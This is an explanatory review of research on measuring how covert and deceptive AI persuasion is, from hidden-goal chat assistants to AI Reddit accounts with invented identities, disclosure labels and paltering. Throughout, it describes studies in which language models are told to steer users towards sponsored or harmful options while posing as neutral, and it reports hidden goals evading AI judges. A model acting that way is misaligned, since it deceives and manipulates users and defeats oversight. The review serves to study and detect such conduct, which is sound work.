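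Participants may also guess better than chance without detecting a hidden aim. An honest adviser recommends something too, and a customer who remembers the recommendation can name it as the direction of steering. Researchers can measure how often this happens by assigning each person in an unsteered group a pretend target, the fund the adviser would have promoted if it were steering them, and counting how often people name it. Only the amount by which steered participants exceed that rate counts as detection.

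### Hits, false alarms and d'

The unsteered group matters just as much for a plain yes-or-no question. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, compares two rates. The hit rate is the share of steered people who report steering, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unsteered people who report it. The measure of detection is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

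where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose 40% of savers who talked with the steering adviser say it tried to steer them, and 25% of savers who talked with a neutral adviser say the same. Then

d' = z(0.40) − z(0.25) = −0.25 − (−0.67) ≈ 0.42

A d' of 0 means that people can't tell whether steering is present. At 0.42, a person with no bias towards either answer would be right about 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

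Without the neutral group, the 40% could mean almost anything, as these invented results show.

| Steered people who report steering | Unsteered people who report steering | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 40% | 25% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 43% | 0.43 |

In the top row, people are suspicious of advisers in general and notice nothing about this one. In the bottom row, a leading question or a wary public has raised both rates, but people detect steering no better than when the rates were 40% and 25%. A regulator who saw only that reports of steering had risen from 40% to 60% would wrongly conclude that the adviser's steering had become easier to detect.

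Subtracting one rate from the other would show most of this, but it treats all gaps of the same size alike. If suspicion rises from 25% without steering to 40% with it, d' is 0.42, while a rise from 1% to 16% gives 1.33, because suspicion is a much better sign of steering when almost nobody voices it without cause. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, so small differences in d' don't mean much.

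An unsteered group is also hard to create, because a model without instructions still has leanings. Some of its users may correctly report being steered, and d' will count those reports as false alarms.

### Judges who read the transcript

An outside reader can look for hidden aims in conversations where nobody questioned the target. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested how well this works in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), using 15 models as company chat assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They first asked each model which of two options it would recommend, then told it to promote the other one. In one scenario, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

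None of the instructions Jiang and colleagues gave the assistant told it to announce its goal. The version they call "overt" only stated the goal. The "covert" version added that the assistant must hide the goal and write like a neutral, balanced adviser. Two other versions told it to hide the goal by writing like a caring friend or by giving only plain facts.

Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish pushes caused by a company's goal from pushes that a model made unprompted. They trained the detectors only on replies from the overt version. The table shows results for the nine open-source models. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen goal-driven push as more suspicious than a randomly chosen spontaneous one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column converts AUROC to d' using d' = √2 × z(AUROC).

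| Instructions | Replies that push the option | AUROC for spotting the goal | Equivalent d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | – | – |
| Goal stated | 54.1% | 94.9% | 2.3 |
| Hide it, like a caring friend | 41.6% | 88.3% | 1.7 |
| Hide it, like a neutral adviser | 26.2% | 61.2% | 0.4 |
| Hide it, with plain facts only | 21.4% | 48.0% | −0.1 |

The assistants pushed the goal less often when it was better hidden. Adding the instruction "hide your aim" is therefore likely to change intensity as well as covertness. If the covert adviser sells less of the fund, that may be because it recommended the fund less often, not because customers trusted it less.

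People found the task difficult too. Two human annotators correctly judged 64% and 80% of 50 pushes from the overt set, and 56% and 66% of 50 from the covert set. With so few items, the 56% could easily be the result of guessing. Two AI judges without special training did worse than chance on covert pushes, with AUROCs of 44.3% and 46.5%. They rated replies with a hidden goal as slightly less suspicious than replies with none, perhaps because models sound more balanced when instructed to.

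How well a goal is hidden also depends on the reader. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on covert replies, and its AUROC for such replies was 95.5%, compared with 61.2% for detectors trained only on overt ones. A covertness score based on transcripts is therefore incomplete without a description of the judge. The score could drop when someone trains a better judge, even if customers notice no more than before.

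When the assistant hid its goal behind neutral advice or plain facts, its technique was much easier to recognise than its goal. Detectors could still tell whether the assistant was exploiting something the customer had disclosed, such as money worries, with an AUROC of about 90%. An auditor could therefore show that the airline's assistant had exploited a customer's poverty without being able to show that the airline had asked it to.

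None of this measures achieved covertness directly. The judges knew that some replies had a hidden goal and were looking for it, unlike a customer asking about a refund. Jiang and colleagues also used single replies to invented customers, and a real customer might become suspicious if the AI repeatedly mentioned the voucher.

### A hidden incentive, with and without psychological strategies

Sahand Sabour and colleagues tested how hidden aims affect people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

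The advisers all ran on GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions. The neutral adviser was told to serve the participant's interests. The second had a hidden incentive of 100 points for moving the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same incentive plus a list of psychological strategies, including charm, guilt and urgency.

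In the emotional scenarios, participants shifted towards a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral adviser, 42.3% with the adviser that had a hidden incentive and 41.5% with the one that had added strategies. The financial results had the same pattern, although the paper's abstract gives the neutral rate as 35.8% and its main text gives it as 28.3%. In the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, the two steering advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by five to eight times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

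Sabour and colleagues avoided the leading question by asking participants for their overall impressions and counting how many mentioned an ulterior motive unprompted. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Adviser | Financial scenarios | Emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 of 40 | 1 of 39 |
| Hidden incentive | 5 of 38 | 3 of 37 |
| Hidden incentive plus strategies | 11 of 38 | 4 of 41 |

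The neutral group makes it possible to calculate d'. Because z(0) is infinite, the usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. In the financial scenarios, d' is then about 1.2 for the hidden incentive alone and 1.7 with strategies. In the emotional scenarios, it is about 0.5 for both. The financial values are fairly high even though most people said nothing, because no one in the neutral group complained, which makes even five complaints informative. They are also fragile, since a single complaint in the neutral group would have lowered the 1.2 to 0.7.

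The added strategies may have made it easier for people to notice what the financial adviser was doing, without making the adviser more effective. That would fit the view that obvious tactics make a persuader less covert. But the difference is only six people, which could be chance.

Sabour and colleagues also treat the advisers' high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were unaware of the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of people found the adviser with the hidden incentive helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. These ratings are weak evidence of covertness, because a shopper can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he wants a sale.

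The paper concludes that hidden objectives alone are enough to sway decisions. The experiment supports the claim that the objectives had an effect, but it doesn't show that hiding them made any difference. The neutral adviser had no harmful objective, so the groups differed both in the adviser's objective and in whether one was hidden from participants. Separating the two effects would take another group, whose adviser has the same objective but tells participants about it.

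*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In the study, a chatbot promoted the worse of two index funds and lowered the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. The objective in Sabour and colleagues' study might therefore have worked about as well if it had been disclosed, at least in the financial scenarios.

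### PUPPET

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues, introduced a framework and dataset called PUPPET, with 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in the US and UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The model had a harmful hidden incentive (such as favouring sponsored products), a prosocial one (such as favouring cheaper products) or none. In half of the six conditions, it had the participant's personal profile. Including prosocial incentives separates covertness from harm, which most studies of hidden aims combine.

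Shen and colleagues tested whether automated manipulation scores could predict how far people's beliefs moved. They had GPT-4o apply the prompts from four earlier tools to every conversation, then compared the scores with the size of each person's belief change, in either direction. The best predictor was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change. The other scores, including those for manipulation and truthfulness, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none reliably different from zero.

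The researchers got better results by asking GPT-4o directly to predict the participant's final belief, given the conversation and the starting belief. The predicted changes correlated at 0.46 with the real ones. Some of that correlation may come from the starting belief alone, since a person who begins at 95 can move down much further than up.

The low correlations don't show that hidden influence is weak or that covertness has no effect on belief, because none of the tools scores how well an aim is hidden. They score signs of manipulation, dishonesty or persuasiveness in the text, so they could give the same low score to an honest conversation and to one that steered the user without showing any of those signs. The scores also measure the model's conduct rather than its effect, as Akbulut and colleagues' cue counts do.

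PUPPET includes a group whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, which is necessary for measuring detection. After using the chatbot, participants rated how manipulative it was from 1 to 7, and the question defined this as having a hidden incentive it was pushing them towards. That wording would suggest a hidden incentive to participants, but equally in every group, so comparing ratings between people whose chatbot had an incentive and people whose chatbot had none would give a usable d'. Shen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

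Like Sabour and colleagues' experiment, PUPPET has no group in which the chatbot reveals its incentive. It can show whether a model with an incentive influences people more than a model without one, and could show how often people notice the incentive, but it can't show how much of the influence depends on their not noticing.

### Hidden identity on Reddit

Participants in both studies knew that they were talking with an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich also hid that when they ran AI accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose posts OpenAI has used to test persuasion. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that a language model wrote them, although the forum's rules required disclosure. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.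 For some replies, another model first inferred the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

Only some layers of covertness were present in this case. The aim to persuade was open, since ChangeMyView users invite persuasion. The source was hidden, and so was the interest, since users didn't know that the replies served a research project. The invented identities also count as deceptiveness because they went beyond leaving the author's nature unstated. A comment that begins "as a rape victim" creates a false belief, which may account for much of the comment's persuasive effect.

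In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments changed users' minds three to six times as often as human comments did. That figure can't isolate the effect of hiding the source, because no accounts posted similar comments labelled as AI. They also noted that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is a weaker measure of achieved covertness than Sabour and colleagues' open question, because nobody asked the users anything and the forum's rules discourage them from accusing one another of bad faith.

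The moderators objected mainly that users had not agreed to take part in an experiment. People who discussed painful subjects with a supposed survivor of abuse had no chance to refuse, and the researchers had profiled some users without permission. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, which exposed no users to AI arguments. The researchers replied that the question was important, that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

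The researchers had a point about consent, since people who expect an AI will look for one. But a study can tell everyone that they may talk with either a person or a program, assign them at random and ask at the end which it was. The warning makes all participants more suspicious, including those who talk with a person, so it raises both hits and false alarms. A raw detection rate would mostly reflect the warning, but d' would still show whether people could tell the difference. However, the result would describe people who had been warned, unlike the Reddit users.

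## Experiments that disclose or conceal the persuader's aim

Researchers can measure how much a persuader gains from staying hidden by giving the model the same instructions for everyone and telling only some people, chosen at random, who is behind the messages or what they are for. Any difference in persuasive effect should then come from what people know. Telling a model to hide its aim doesn't isolate this effect, because it also tends to make the model push less, as it did with Jiang and colleagues' chat assistants.

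A written message is identical for participants who are told the persuader's aim and those who aren't. In a conversation, only the persuader's instructions stay the same, because a saver who knows her adviser is selling something may ask harder questions and get different answers.

### Warnings and sponsorship labels

Research on disclosure in advertising usually starts from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the model, people build up beliefs over their lives about how others try to persuade them. When they recognise an attempt, they can use these beliefs to analyse it and decide how to respond, which doesn't always mean resisting. Recognising an attempt can also change what the message means to them. For example, a reader may take a blogger's praise for running shoes as a friendly tip until they learn that the manufacturer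 paid for it.

In forewarning experiments, researchers tell people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn reviewed these experiments in 2003 and concluded that a warning generally makes people harder to persuade once the message arrives.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on paid promotion that looks like ordinary media, such as product placement in films and sponsored blog posts. The papers compared people who saw a disclosure with people who didn't. A positive correlation in the table means that disclosure increased the response.

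| Response | Average correlation with disclosure | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | .255 | Yes |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | .257 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | .110 | Yes |
| Belief in the source or message | −.132 | Yes |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | Yes |
| Intention to buy or act | −.023 | No |

For groups of equal size, a correlation of .257 corresponds to a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations, and a correlation of −.108 to a difference of about −0.22. Disclosure therefore changed what people knew more than it changed their opinion of the brand. It had no detectable effect on their intentions, so an attempt can become much less covert and still keep most of its persuasive effect.

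The wording of a disclosure affected what people learned from it. Disclosures that mentioned the intent to persuade correlated at .449 with understanding that intent, compared with .203 for other disclosures, though the higher figure comes from only six results. Disclosures that used the word "advertising" did more than other disclosures to make people recognise an advertisement (.418 against .204).

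Eisend and colleagues also modelled how disclosure lowers opinions of a brand. Understanding the intent to persuade had an estimated effect of −.326 on attitude to the brand. Multiplying this by the effect of disclosure on understanding (.257 × −.326 ≈ −.08) gives most of the overall correlation of −.108 between disclosure and attitude. Recognising that something was an advertisement helped people remember the brand but had no reliable effect on their attitude to it. This suggests that a label protects people only if it makes them think about what the persuader wants. But the link between understanding and attitude is only a correlation, and people who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to suspect its motives.

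Disclosures hurt brands most when they came after the content (−.348, compared with −.048 for other timings). People who learn about a sponsor at the end may feel tricked, while those who know from the start can discount the message as they go.

### Telling people that an AI wrote the message

Labels that identify a source as AI are the simplest disclosure to add to a chatbot or an article. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read one of four messages written by GPT-4o, each supporting a different policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told the third nothing about the author.

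Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no reliable difference. The AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8), so a small penalty for AI authorship is still possible. Among people who believed the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels was −1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded somewhat less well to the AI label than to the human one.

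The label did give people new information. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI was the author. But the label also described the model as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines. The researchers picked policies on which few people hold firm views, so the results may not apply to more familiar disputes.

The 9.74 points are the change from before reading to after. The experiment had no comparison group that read nothing, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. That doesn't affect the comparison between labels, because it would apply equally to all three groups.

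### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026, compared a label of this kind with a disclosure of the chatbot's aim. Its 1,500 UK participants each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6-terra and was instructed to persuade them using facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Its server had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to the disclosure.

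| Group | What participants saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 |
| AI label | A card saying that their partner "is an AI chatbot, not a person", then a banner saying the same during the chat | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent | The same card, plus the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, its method, part of its actual instructions, and the fact that it had orders not to mention its goal. The banner repeated that it had instructions to change their opinion | 6.3 |

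People had to stay on the page with the card for at least ten seconds. After adjusting for starting opinions, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1). Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies.

The two disclosures remove different layers of covertness. The AI label reveals only the source, while the longer card reveals the aim and the technique. People already knew the source, since 98% of those who saw no label said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot. Almost a third of that group remembered a label that wasn't there. But AI labels can't fail only because they tell people what they already know, since the labels in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment told many readers something new and still had no clear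 effect. People have little reason to doubt an argument merely because it comes from a machine, but they have more reason if they know that someone built the machine to change their mind.

People who knew the aim argued back more. They reported looking for flaws in what the chatbot said, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it in the chat, about twice the share in the other groups. They also rated it colder and more manipulative but were not reliably angrier, so a questionnaire that measured resistance only by anger would have missed most of the disclosure's effects. Forceful wording, by contrast, tends to make people angry.

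The chatbot made factual claims at about the same rate in every group, and around 95% or 96% of them were accurate. People who knew the chatbot's aim were less persuaded, even though they chatted for slightly longer and so received more claims, about 8.9 each compared with 8.0 in the group with no disclosure.

About 79% of those who saw the longer card remembered the disclosure of intent. If the disclosure affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them would be about 8.6 points, which is the raw difference of 6.66 points divided by the 0.777 difference in recall between the two labelled groups.

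It is less clear which part of the card made the difference, because it revealed the aim, the method and the order to keep quiet about the aim all at once. Learning that a chatbot has secret orders could make people distrust it more than learning that it is meant to persuade them. A bank's AI adviser with no secret orders might therefore lose fewer sales by announcing that its job is to promote a particular fund.

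The other groups may also have been partly aware of the aim, because the researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who saw no disclosure scored 4.6 out of 7 on questions about whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and the card raised this by only about 0.6. The experiment therefore compared partial awareness with fuller awareness. Disclosure might reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more if people had believed it to be neutral.

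People who knew the chatbot's aim also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them. Participants were paid and had to complete at least two rounds of chat, so the experiment can't show how many people would have ignored the campaign altogether.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* varied disclosure in one comparison and concealment in another. Its 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers in the US, chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The system randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

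One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, usually with the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results didn't differ reliably between models. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

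| Group | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top of the results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the list, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | Strong persuasion, never disclosed | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Strong persuasion, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
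| Hidden persuasion | Subtle persuasion that avoids suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with a chatbot without that instruction. The model praised sponsored books in superlatives almost every time and tied them to the reader's tastes. It also played down the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. It rarely made outright false claims about the sponsored books. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did, and it may be harder to notice because a dull description doesn't look like an attempt to persuade.

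Detection accuracy was low mainly because people failed to notice any bias. Those who did notice bias under active persuasion were right about 80% of the books they named. About 11% of people in the placement groups also reported bias, which gives a rough false-alarm rate. With chat placement as the baseline, detection sensitivity (d') is about 0.5 for active persuasion, 1.0 for labelled persuasion and 0.2 for hidden persuasion, though chat placement wasn't wholly free of steering.

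#### What the labels changed

The active and labelled persuasion conditions come closest to differing only in what people knew. The chatbot behaved almost identically in both. It wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about other books when there were no labels, and 64 more when there were. But when the label was visible, it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The warning and labels nearly doubled detection accuracy, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance (95% interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8). The labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

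Even with the labels, six in ten people said they had noticed no bias. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have noticed the promotion but not considered it bias, since marking advertisements is fairly open. In that case, the 35.1% understates how many people knew what the chatbot was doing.

Greubel and colleagues likewise found that disclosing a bank's interest left its chatbot just as influential. This finding and the books result seem to conflict with the political experiment, where disclosure halved persuasion. The books result may conflict less than it seems to, because its interval includes a fall of up to 15.2 points, which would be 44% of the 34.4 points that active persuasion added. The disclosures also differed in content. The "Sponsored" label disclosed a commercial interest in a book, while the political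 card disclosed that the chatbot had orders to change the reader's opinion. Readers also have little reason to refuse a sponsored novel that appeals to them, but they may care more about protecting their political views.

#### What hiding the aim changed

Telling the model to hide its persuasion roughly halved detection accuracy, but it also cut sponsored choices by 20.5 points. The models in both groups were told never to reveal their aim, so this drop doesn't show that covert persuasion is weaker than open persuasion. The models differed in how hard they pushed. One was encouraged to be explicit and persuade strongly, while the one told to hide its persuasion was also told to be subtle and keep all the descriptions to a similar length.

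| How sponsored books compared with the others | Active persuasion | Hidden persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the description | 67 more | 29 more |
| Link to the reader's own tastes | 65 points more often | 33 points more often |
| Caveats and warnings | 55 points less often | 38 points less often |
| Flat, minimal description | 42 points less often | 8 points less often |

The researchers estimated how much of the 20.5-point drop came from such changes. For each tactic, they multiplied the change in its use, *a*, by the strength of its association with choosing a sponsored book, *b*, and added up the results:

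total drop = unexplained drop + Σ(a × b)

The gap in flat descriptions, one of the eleven tactics, shrank by 34 points. A 100-point gap was associated with an 18.9-point higher rate of sponsored choices, so this tactic accounts for about 0.34 × 18.9 ≈ 6.4 points of the drop in that rate. All eleven tactics together accounted for 11.8 points. When the researchers added measures of wording, such as length and confidence, only 1.7 points remained unexplained.

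On this estimate, hiding the aim made the model less persuasive, almost entirely because it used fewer sales tactics. The estimate isn't conclusive, because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the tactics. A model may have used more tactics on readers who already seemed interested, which would make the tactics look more effective than they were. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that persuasion works less well just because readers don't notice it.

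A fairer test of concealment would add a group that saw the same subtle descriptions, but with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. Comparing the four persuasion groups would show how much each property mattered, and whether labels protect people better against subtle persuasion than against a hard sell.

#### Who was both persuaded and unaware?

The researchers say the most worrying result is that hidden persuasion still influenced people but was rarely detected. But the averages don't show how many people were persuaded without knowing it. Someone who chose a sponsored book might have noticed the bias and liked the book anyway, and someone who noticed nothing might have chosen an unsponsored one.

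The averages limit how many people could have been persuaded without noticing bias. Assuming the chatbot put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen, active persuasion changed the choices of 34.4% of people. Since 22.3% noticed bias, the share persuaded without noticing lies between 12.1% (34.4 − 22.3), if everyone who noticed was also persuaded, and 34.4%, if none of them were. On the same assumption, hidden persuasion changed the choices of only 13.8% of people, so at most 13.8% were persuaded without noticing, and possibly none were.

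The two ranges barely overlap. Hiding the aim therefore probably reduced the number of people who were steered without realising it. Although it made detection much rarer, it also steered far fewer people. A regulator looking only at detection accuracy would have concluded that hidden persuasion was more dangerous. Counting the people in each group who chose a sponsored book and noticed nothing, then subtracting the same count for chat placement, would give a better estimate than either average.

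#### When people found out

Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers take this as evidence that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. They then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, but by only 1.2 points in the search placement group.

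The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. If they had already learned everything that mattered from the labels, fewer of them should have changed their minds after a second disclosure. The researchers suggest that people learned more from an explanation of how the chatbot had steered them than from the word "Sponsored". Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, though. The system chose sponsored books at random, so those books were probably about as good as the others. People might react more strongly on learning that an adviser had steered them into an expensive fund.

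### Interfaces that point out tactics

A warning before a conversation can disclose a chatbot's aim but can't show people which sentences to watch for. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that names manipulative tactics as the chatbot uses them. They tested it on 488 people in the US who asked for advice on everyday topics, such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people towards high-risk decisions. It used tactics from the PUPPET framework, including flattery and false scarcity.

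Half the participants had an ordinary chat window. The other half saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each reply that used a tactic had a small tag labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might work on the reader and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

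People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points, a difference of 12 points or about 0.5 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis that Smith and colleagues cite found effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 for forewarning and for inoculation, which prepares people to resist arguments before they hear them. The interface may therefore work slightly better than a warning, but the studies differ too much to compare directly.

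With the interface, participants' belief that the chatbot had good intentions also fell, from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, while their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. Even so, they confronted it about manipulation in fewer than 5% of their messages. They disputed what it had said in 28% and carried on with the conversation in about 40%. A researcher who looked for suspicion only in the transcript would have greatly underestimated how much participants knew.

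The interface disclosed that the chatbot might be manipulating people, what it might gain and how each tactic worked. No group saw only the opening notice, so the notice alone might have produced most of the benefit. People may also have been reluctant to admit changing their minds after the researchers' own software had labelled the chatbot manipulative.

The chatbot's behaviour wasn't completely fixed either, because it was instructed to back off when a participant resisted. If the tags made people resist sooner, the chatbot may also have become gentler, and some of the 12 points would then come from lower intensity. Scoring the pressure in each group's transcripts would show whether this happened.

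The remaining shift of 3.3 points also does not show that the chatbot influenced people. The system offered people topics on which their starting belief was low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. A group that discussed something unrelated would show how much of the movement in both groups came from this tendency.

Identifying the tactics is a bigger obstacle to using such an interface outside a laboratory. The tags came from a plan in which the chatbot recorded, before each reply, which tactic and incentive it was going to use, if any. A real company's adviser wouldn't disclose such a plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two researchers who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and an AI classifier's agreement with them was little better than chance (0.01 to 0.11).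 A detector that inaccurate would also put warnings on honest replies. Every chatbot in the experiment had a harmful aim, so it is still unknown how much good advice people would reject because of false tags.

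## How deceptiveness is measured

A bank's adviser can honestly disclose the fee the bank earns from a fund and still mislead a saver, either by inflating the returns or by quoting true returns that give her a false idea of the risk. Researchers measure deceptiveness by checking whether the persuader's statements are true, whether the target's beliefs are accurate, or whether the persuader contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. These checks often give different results, partly because people can be misled without being told anything false.

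### Misleading without lying

Research on deception traditionally separated telling lies from keeping quiet about the truth. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes a third kind of deception, paltering, which is the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Suppose the bank's fund has gained an average of 6% a year over the past decade but lost a quarter of its value in one of those years. If the saver asks whether it has ever had a bad year, the adviser could lie and say no, or palter by replying that it has averaged 6% a year. If she remarks that the fund must be as safe as her bank account, the adviser could say nothing and let the mistake stand, which Rogers and colleagues call lying by omission.

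The communication researcher Steven McCornack proposed a different scheme, information manipulation theory, in 1992. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people expect one another to say enough, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. A speaker can mislead a listener by quietly breaking one of these expectations. The table applies the theory to the saver's question "What does the fund cost?"

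| Expectation | How the adviser could break it |
|---|---|
| Quantity (say enough) | Gives the yearly charge but leaves out the exit fee |
| Quality (tell the truth) | Says the charge is 0.5% when it is 1.5% |
| Relation (stay relevant) | Replies that the fund has won awards |
| Manner (be clear) | Says the charges are "in line with similar products" |

Only the second answer has to contain a falsehood. *Deception, trust, and credibility*, a thesis on deception in negotiation, explains that breaking an expectation counts as deceptive in this theory when the speaker does it to mislead. A transcript shows that an answer was vague or incomplete but not why, so a scorer who reads only the transcript could mistake a clumsy chatbot for a deceptive one.

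Palters, which are true but misleading statements, can work nearly as well as lies. In a face-to-face experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 80 students to sell land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. Each student asked a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, whether the land was for commercial use. It always was. Some buyers admitted this, some lied and said they would build housing, and the rest paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

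| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the land was for commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The difference between the palter and the lie could be chance, but with so few sellers, lying could still have an advantage of up to about $3.7 million. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth, so asking them about trust before then wouldn't have exposed the deception.

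One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. In *Living #49*, Many Co-Authors' public record of where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say she had no part in collecting the data for this experiment. The fourth didn't know whether she had.

People also seem to find paltering easier to justify. In another of the paper's experiments, participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. When the misleading option was a palter, 71% chose it over the truth, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie offered a better chance of a sale (80%, versus 60% for the palter).

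### Where deceptiveness overlaps with covertness

Covertness and deceptiveness overlap when a persuader lies about its own identity or aim, for example by telling the saver "I have no stake in what you choose". Each can also occur without the other. An adviser that keeps quiet about the bank's fee is being covert but hasn't said anything false, and one that openly declares its commission can still deceive the saver by making up returns.

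Silence can become deceptive partway through a conversation. If the saver says she is glad to get neutral advice and the adviser doesn't correct her, its silence about the fee becomes a lie by omission in Rogers and colleagues' sense. This happens without any change in the adviser's behaviour, because the saver has revealed a false belief. Scorers therefore need to read the target's messages as well as the model's.

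Posing as a neutral source can also mislead people, even when every fact is right. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The paper cites a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which is indifferent to truth but has no hidden agenda. An adviser that poses as neutral while pushing a fund resembles the hard kind.

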